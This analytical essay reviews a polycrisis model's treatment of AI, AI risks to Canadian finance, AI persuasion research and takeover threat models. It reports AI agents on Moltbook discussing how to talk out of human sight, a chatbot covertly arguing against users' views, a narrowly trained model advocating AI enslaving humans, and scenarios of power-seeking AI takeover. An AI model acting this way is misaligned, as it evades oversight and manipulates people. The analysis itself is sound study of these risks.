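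| 3A | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| 3C | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | | |

1. Start with the scenario 1B, 2A, 3C and add up those three rows. The totals are 3 and −3 for the states of descriptor 1, 1 and −1 for descriptor 2, and 2, −2 and 0 for descriptor 3.
2. Check whether each descriptor is in its highest-scoring state. Descriptor 2 is. Descriptor 1 is in state B, which scores 6 less than state A. Descriptor 3 is in state C, which scores 2 less than state A.
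3. Change the descriptor with the larger shortfall, which moves descriptor 1 from B to A.
4. Add up the rows again. The totals are now 3 and −3, 3 and −3, and 1, −3 and 2. Every descriptor is in its highest-scoring state, so the procedure stops at 1A, 2A, 3C.

A scenario that passes this test is an attractor, because its parts reinforce one another. An attractor's weight is the number of unstable scenarios that end up at it. Homer-Dixon compares this weight to the width of a basin.

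The rule in step 3 matters a great deal. The 2025 version of the PCM instead changed every ill-fitting descriptor at once. In this example, that would move descriptors 1 and 3 to state A, but the new totals would then favour 1B and 3C, where the example began, so the scenario would cycle forever. Something similar probably happened in the full model. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) lists weights for 11 attractors that add up to 3.59 million, so about 460,000 scenarios reached none of them. Version 3.0 changes one descriptor at a time and forbids some jumps. For instance, health cannot go from a high burden of disease to a low one without passing through medium.

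### Three states for information technology

Information technology can have a limited, managed or unmanaged rollout. For each state of each descriptor, the team also chose a wellbeing score from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The April slides describe three of the 11 attractors in detail, and each has a different state of information technology:

| Attractor | Rollout | Wellbeing score for rollout | Other features | Weight |
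|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | Unmanaged | 0 | Illiberal democracy, civil and proxy wars, low growth | 1,674,576 |
| Mad Max | Limited | 2 | Failed states, widespread violence, economic collapse | 688,451 |
| Hope Attractor | Managed | 4 | Strong democracy, low violence, guided growth | 51,733 |

None of the three labels mentions AI, and the slides leave the definitions to supplementary material. But AI is evidently a large part of what the team has in mind. *Wicked problems, virtuous solutions* (Hancock, 2026), a newspaper column on a talk Homer-Dixon gave in August, lists "a managed roll out of AI" among the features of the Hope Attractor.

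The 2025 results help clarify what the labels mean, because they list every state of every attractor. Limited rollout occurs in four attractors, all with failing transport and a fragmented world order. The label therefore seems to describe societies too broken to spread the technology, and it is unclear which label would fit a prosperous world that chose to hold AI back.

Managed rollout occurs in the Hope Attractor and in two attractors with international war, one of them a strong autocracy. The second war attractor is identical to one of the unmanaged attractors except that it has international war instead of civil and proxy wars, and managed instead of unmanaged rollout. The team may have judged that governments take control of technology in wartime. But in the April wellbeing scores, the two kinds of war are equally bad and managed rollout scores four points higher than unmanaged, so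 the world at international war scores better overall. "Managed" seems to mean only that somebody controls the rollout, which is good or bad depending on who it is and what they want.

The same problem affects "High-tech Autocracy", an attractor that Homer-Dixon introduced in August 2026 in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor*. Its name suggests that it combines authoritarian government with advanced technology. The model had ten attractors by then, and according to Hancock, only High-tech Autocracy and the Hope Attractor were better than today. Soros had feared that AI would strengthen societies of this type, but in the model one is both stable and an improvement. That ranking depends heavily on the scoring. In the April version, a strong autocracy scored only two points less than a strong democracy, so a single technological gain could offset the loss of political freedom, a trade-off many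 people would weigh differently.

### Loss of control and superintelligence

The three states describe how widely a technology spreads and whether anyone governs it, but not how capable it is. They therefore have no obvious place for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) reports that some analysts worry AI able to improve itself could become vastly more capable than people and escape human control. This could happen during an unmanaged rollout, during a managed one if the managers had misjudged the AI's goals, or inside a laboratory before any rollout.

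The team could add a fourth state for loss of control of AI. This would take 84 new scores, 42 for its effects on the other descriptors' states and 42 for their effects on it, and would raise the number of scenarios to 5.4 million. The experiment would be reasonable, since the institute wants other people to modify the model. But a descriptor has no influence on itself in the matrix, so the other ten systems would determine whether AI stayed out of control. People who worry about superintelligence fear that nothing could reverse a loss of control. The team could represent this by forbidding any move out of the new state, but then the model couldn't be used to test whether loss of control is permanent.

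A more serious problem is that the scores measure the team's confidence that an influence exists, not its size. A zero can mean that one system has no effect on another, that opposite effects cancel out, or that nobody knows. An effect of AI that might be enormous but is very uncertain may therefore count for nothing, while a small, well-understood effect counts in full. Homer-Dixon has said that nobody knows much about where AI is going, so a scorer who agreed with him would have to score many of its effects as zero.

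The model also has no descriptor for what people believe, although *Commanding Hope* treats worldviews as one of the three supports of society. The model can therefore reflect the loss of a shared reality, Homer-Dixon's main worry about AI, only indirectly, for instance in the score for how an unmanaged rollout affects democracy.

The PCM is better suited to harms that build up through other systems. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a catastrophe of this kind, in which disinformation and concentrated wealth and power worsen one another. The matrix already has cells for the effects of technology on government and inequality, and for the effects of government and inequality on each other.

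### Weights and probabilities

When the team first ran the model, the computer crashed. On the next attempt the Hope Attractor came last in the list of results, and Homer-Dixon told the Canada School of Public Service that "our jaws dropped". It came last because it had the smallest weight. That weight has since changed a good deal:

| Date | Attractors | Weight of Hope Attractor | Share of scenarios | Weight of Mad Max, later "Collapse" |
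|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | 11,118 | 0.3% | 539,844 |
| November 2025 | 11 | about 100,000 | 2.5% | about 500,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | 51,733 | 1.3% | 688,451 |
| August 2026 | 10 | about 67,000 | 1.7% | about 677,000 |

The November figures come from *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), a report on a webinar in which Homer-Dixon called the model "somewhat crude" and said that the rules for moving scenarios affect the outcome. Both the rule and the scores changed between August 2025 and April 2026. Mad Max now has a different energy state, which the rule change cannot explain because the rule affects only which attractor an unstable scenario reaches, not which scenarios are stable. The published totals do not show how much of the Hope Attractor's growth came from each change. The growth is not evidence that the world's prospects improved. The attractor called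 Illiberal blocs has the same 11 states as one in the 2025 results, and its weight nearly tripled over the same period.

These weights would be probabilities only if the world were equally likely to start from any of the 4.05 million scenarios. Many of those scenarios are absurd, such as a world without working states but with strong global government. The world also has only one starting point, which in the August 2026 slides leads to the "Deterioration" attractor unless people intervene. Homer-Dixon nonetheless encouraged reading the weights as probabilities when he wrote in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (2025) that highly stable outcomes could persist and "are thus probable".

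Weights also depend on how many states the team gives each descriptor. If it split "strong democracy" into two similar states, the share of scenarios with a strong democracy would rise from a fifth to a third without any change in the world.

The odds Homer-Dixon gave the Canada School of Public Service in February 2026 do not match the weights either. He put Mad Max at about 30 percent and Illiberal Decline, a group of similar bad attractors, at 30 to 50 percent. In the 2025 results, their shares of the scenarios were 13 and 75 percent. He gave no figure for the Hope Attractor, but his other odds leave 20 to 40 percent for everything else, far more than the Hope Attractor's share in any version. He presented these odds as results of the model, but they look more like his own judgment, though he may be right to depart from the weights.

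Distance is a more useful measure than weight for someone who wants to reach the Hope Attractor. In the April slides, one scenario in its basin is only four steps from the present, two in material systems and two in social ones. If people could bring that scenario about, the model implies that the world would move the rest of the way without further help. But a single step can be enormous, such as moving the whole world from low growth to guided growth.

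### Bias, and Claude's version of the matrix

Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values inevitably influence their judgments, that their team cannot reflect every worldview, and that turning expert intuition into numbers can remove nuance. They promised a codebook and written reasons for every score, and said they were testing the model for bias. They also expect their errors to be "generally unbiased" and so to cancel out.

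This last assumption is doubtful. In nine of its 11 descriptors, the Hope Attractor has the best state on the team's wellbeing scale. The exceptions are world order, which is second best, and climate, with warming of 2.5 to 4°C by 2100. Good things may support one another, as democracy and public health plausibly do, but people also tend to assume this. If the scorers did too, their errors would all favor the same result, and the model would show a stable good world even if good things didn't support one another. The climate result and High-tech Autocracy are some evidence against such a bias, since a scorer who just matched good with good would be unlikely to produce either.

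To check its judgments, the team taught Anthropic's Claude the structure and mathematics of the PCM, then asked it to produce its own matrix with reasons for the scores. According to the August 2026 slides, after eight hours Claude produced a matrix in which 40 percent of the scores were identical to the team's and 86 percent were within one point. The matrix had six attractors, of which five were bad and one was nearly identical to the Hope Attractor.

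The agreement is hard to judge without knowing how much to expect by chance. Two people picking at random from the seven available scores would match 14 percent of the time and come within one point 39 percent of the time. Claude did much better than that, but real scores probably cluster around zero, which makes agreement easier. In the invented matrix from the April slides, someone who entered zero everywhere would match 38 percent of the scores exactly and be within one point on 66 percent of them. The slides don't include the same calculation for the full matrix, which would show how impressive Claude's figures are.

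Claude was also not an independent judge. It used the team's descriptors and states, so it was connecting the same good and bad options. The slides do not describe what the lessons included, and Claude may have seen the 2025 results, which had been public for a year and set out the Hope Attractor in full. Even if it had not, it would have learned about the world from much the same literature as the team. By Homer-Dixon's argument about lopsided training data, Claude would share the experts' blind spots, so its agreement with the experts could not reveal them.

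The exercise is better evidence that the Hope Attractor does not depend on a few particular scores. About 1,100 of the 1,832 scores differed in Claude's matrix, most by a single point. These differences reduced the number of attractors from ten to six, but the Hope Attractor was still among them.

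## How AI could spread or deepen other crises

The Polycrisis Core Model can use a score from −3 to +3 to show that an unmanaged technology weakens democracy, but it doesn't describe how a problem would spread from a data centre to a bank or an election. Most of the work on how this could happen comes from Homer-Dixon's colleagues, especially Christopher Collins, a fellow in the institute's polycrisis programme who writes mostly about finance and geopolitics. Homer-Dixon may not share Collins's conclusions about AI.

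### Three kinds of risk for Canadian finance

In *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, a June report for the Global Risk Institute, Collins (2026) sorts the dangers into operational, investment and downstream risks.

Relying on AI and the data centres that run it creates operational risks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, so a long outage at one of them could disrupt several large Canadian banks at once. Data centres could use 14 percent of Canada's electricity by 2030 if developers build everything they have planned. Diesel generators can keep a data centre running for hours, but not for the days or weeks that a major grid failure might last. Collins also cites a SailPoint survey in which 80 percent of companies said their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision)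 had done something unintended. SailPoint sells security software, so the figure deserves some caution.

Investment risks come from owning or lending to AI companies. Seven American technology companies make up over 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, a share index that many funds copy. Four of the seven planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and the industry increasingly borrows to pay for such projects. Collins takes no position on whether this is a bubble, but he cites an estimate that a crash could destroy more than US$30 trillion. He points out that railways and the internet ruined many early investors before proving as important as their promoters had hoped.

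Collins thinks banks are least prepared for downstream risks, which are AI's effects on politics, work and relations between states. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least $156 billion of data centre projects in 2025. A conflict over Taiwan, where one company made 70 percent of the world's semiconductors that year, could cost the world economy $2 trillion to $10 trillion. Collins also cites a finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 16 percent relative to other workers.

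### From a drought to an investment portfolio

Collins's main concern is that these risks set each other off, and he illustrates this with a scenario:

1. A severe drought hits a region with many data centres. Water for cooling runs short, and air conditioning strains the power grid.
2. The data centres cut back, and customers begin to doubt that the cloud is reliable.
3. As the drought continues, banks that depend on AI get worse service.
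4. The drought draws attention to how much water and power AI uses. Opposition grows, and governments restrict water use and tighten their reviews of new projects.
5. Investors lower their forecasts for data centres, and shares in the sector fall.
6. The losses spread through share indexes and related holdings to every institution with a lot of money in AI.

Collins calls the scenario plausible and gives no references for the steps, but other parts of his report support some of them.

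The effect of the drought on data centres is mostly conjecture. The investment research firm MSCI found that about a quarter of today's data centres, and nearly a third of those under construction, are in regions likely to face greater water scarcity by 2050. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 29 percent of the city's water in 2021. Data centres are therefore vulnerable, but Collins gives no example of a drought that forced one to cut back. Droughts also develop slowly, so operators would usually have time to move work elsewhere or switch to air cooling, though air cooling needs more electricity, which might be scarce in a hot, dry summer.

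There is better evidence that problems at data centres can disrupt banks. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted banking and payments in the region. But a drone strike gives no warning, so it is weak evidence of how a shortage that builds over months would affect banks.

Evidence for the political step was already strong in June. Several places in the United States and Europe had temporarily banned new data centres, and permit delays had helped cause the first fall in American data centre construction since 2020.

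Losses at a few large companies spread through a stock index almost mechanically. If seven companies make up 30 percent of an index and lose a fifth of their value, the index falls 6 percent even if no other share moves. Such a fall is much less certain to endanger banks, because the danger depends on how much they have lent to the companies losing value.

The scenario is also more likely than a six-step chain would normally be, because shares can fall in two ways. Outages at data centres can cause the fall, or voters can turn against data centres during a drought and investors can react to the voters, even if no data centre shuts down.

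### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Five months later, AI shares fell sharply for political reasons, without a drought. Data centres lost 40 of 41 ballot measures in the American midterm elections of 3 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters in ten states backed restrictions. They were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

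Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies was down 5.9 percent when Reuters filed its story, which The Korea Times published as *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Nvidia, which makes AI chips, was down 9 percent, and CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres and rents out their computing power, was down 12 percent.

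Investors were lowering their forecasts, as in Collins's fifth step. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data centre capacity due in the United States in 2028. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes the usually optimistic analyst Dan Ives, who now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

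The losses also spread beyond AI companies, though less sharply. The power equipment maker GE Vernova fell about 6 percent and the electricity producer Constellation Energy 3 percent. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Later in the month, BNN Bloomberg's *AI stocks weighing on U.S. and Canadian markets following Monday’s rally* (2026) reported that the same worries were pulling down Canadian shares. American state pension funds had at least $578 billion in AI stocks, according to Ehsan's *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI* (2026). The funds lost only part of that amount.

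Neither Reuters nor Oreskovic mentions a water shortage, a cloud failure or worse service at a bank. An investment manager told Reuters to expect more opposition over the strain on power grids and water systems. So everyday use of water and power was enough to cause a backlash, even without a climate disaster.

The scenario also leaves out the cost of borrowing, although Collins discusses debt elsewhere in the report. American interest rates had risen late in the summer, and investors already doubted that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and most of that loss came before the election. The vote looks like the trigger for the fall on 5 November, and debt like the underlying stress.

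Slower construction would relieve some of the pressure on power and water, a kind of dampening effect that the institute's diagrams tend to leave out. But it might only shift that pressure to other countries. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the election that every big cloud company was now considering whether to build outside the United States.

### False information and persuasion

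Data centres matter mainly to the places that host them and the people who invest in them, but false information could worsen almost any crisis. AI makes convincing fakes easier to make, so there are more of them, and people who know this may come to distrust genuine evidence too. A society that cannot agree on the facts will be slower to deal with a pandemic or a drought.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, generalizes the last part of this argument, saying that some harms are especially dangerous because they weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others. False information is one of his examples. Inequality can also cause unrest that weakens the state, and repeated emergencies can use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people may see little reason to act if private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the consequences.

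Homer-Dixon's Vox article doesn't mention AI, but in it he describes some of the conditions that could let AI spread or deepen other crises. He says the falling cost of communication is the most important reason people are now so closely connected. Computers have brought the price of generating, storing and distributing a bit of information close to zero. He adds that people all over the world choose from a handful of social media platforms, an example of the uniformity he compares to a field of identical corn.

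This could fit with the worry he expressed to Jacobsen, that people are retreating into separate bubbles of knowledge, because the same few platforms can show each user something different. A false story could spread around the world quickly, while the correction reached mainly people who already doubted it. Homer-Dixon does not spell this out, but it would explain how people who use the same platforms could become divided.

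There is good evidence that fakes are cheap to make and can do damage for a short time. In 2023 a fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in the American stock market. The dip was brief because people soon found out that the image was false, so exposing the fake limited the damage. Collins also cites a study that documented AI-generated content moving the prices of individual shares by 3 to 7 percent before anyone could check it. There is much weaker evidence that fakes reduce trust in general or slow the response to other crises. Bales, who finished his paper in February 2025, thought that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on elections up to then.

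Research on AI persuasion is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

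Together these results suggest that AI is very persuasive when people know they are in an argument, and much less so when it covertly argues its case in conversations about other things. That is somewhat reassuring about covert influence campaigns, though the difference may partly reflect how seldom the topic came up. Neither experiment tested the main worry. Changing someone's mind about a policy is different from making people doubt all evidence, and an experiment on individuals cannot show whether a whole society becomes slower to act.

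Open persuasion can also repair shared knowledge. Bales cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If people will listen to a chatbot that argues openly, its effect on shared knowledge depends heavily on who decides what it argues for.

### Moltbook

Collins has also written about who should be responsible for what AI systems do. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had almost two million members. The agents complained about their human owners, founded religions and discussed how to communicate without people watching. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI becomes superintelligent and uncontrollable.

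Collins and Boulos, in *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*, argue that the agents were only acting out science fiction from their training data. A security flaw also let people add their own posts. Collins and Boulos were more worried by the site's flaws, since researchers could have taken it over within minutes. They expect attackers to trick agents into giving away credit card details, and they think viruses may pass from one agent to another. They conclude that "the most imminent threat is chaos and lack of accountability".

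They propose making users and developers liable for direct harm, letting customers move their data to another company, and requiring that any agent be able to communicate with any other. Liability is the most convincing proposal, because it gives developers a reason to fix flaws before someone exploits them. In Homer-Dixon's framework, the last proposal would reduce one risk and increase another. It would help small companies compete, so people would depend less on a few similar systems, but it would also connect the agents more closely, which would help a virus spread.

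Collins and Boulos are probably right about Moltbook, but the fact that one website was not the start of a takeover is weak evidence of how far away a takeover is. An agent acting out a script can still be dangerous if it has access to someone's email or bank account.

### Superintelligence and takeover

Collins's report spends about a page on superintelligence. It treats both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities) as "low-probability scenarios" that deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. Collins gives no figure or date for either. He says a well-publicised loss of control over an AI system could make investors reassess the whole industry. A very mild version of this may have happened in September 2026, when the Nasdaq fell 147 points, or roughly half a percent, after AI executives called for a slowdown, as CBS News reported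 in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives very different odds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

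These forecasts could easily be wrong. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and they changed a lot in a single update. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. But halving the 35 to 65 percent would still leave a probability of about 18 to 33 percent, which no bank would consider low for a serious loss.

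Collins may still be right that a disaster is unlikely, since AI could outperform every expert and remain under control. His phrase "low-probability scenarios" covers both the arrival of such AI and the harm it might do, which need separate estimates. He wrote five months before the update, but it is now hard to call the arrival of such AI improbable without giving an argument.

Bales distinguishes AI takeover from the harm caused by interacting crises. In a takeover, power-seeking AI systems seize control of society and either drive humanity extinct or create a world that people would not want. In a polycrisis, even if no AI plans it, disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and inequality worsen one another until a few people or states hold almost all power, or until people have gradually handed most decisions to AI. Companies and governments might hand over decisions because competitors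 that used AI more would beat them. The systems could then pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about.

Bales also argues that a takeover is more plausible in a society already in polycrisis. AI systems might hold much of the power by then, so a takeover would require less capable AI. A divided and exhausted society would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. He considers the reply that earlier AI disasters would make people more careful, but doubts this would make up for the damage to society's ability to act.

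He assumes in his paper that nobody dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI pursues its goals insatiably. The last two assumptions set aside the conditions under which a takeover would be most likely, so the paper does not show, or claim to show, that interacting crises are a bigger danger than takeover. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, the assumption about the pace of change could fail within a few years, because AI that did the work of the best researchers might greatly speed up its own development. Bales replies that even a short period of manageable change would be worth handling well. His reply is a good reason to study polycrisis, but not to worry less about takeover.

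The polycrisis view is most likely to understate the risk of an AI takeover when people use it to decide what to do. Bales tentatively recommends preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate. Both would make a takeover harder, but neither would reveal whether an AI system has dangerous goals or how to change them. Collins mentions research in which training a model on one narrow task made it behave badly elsewhere, even advocating that AI enslave humans. He advises monitoring such risks and planning for different scenarios. This is sensible for a bank, which can do little about how AI companies train their models, but a government that did only this would neglect the technical research that could make a takeover less likely.
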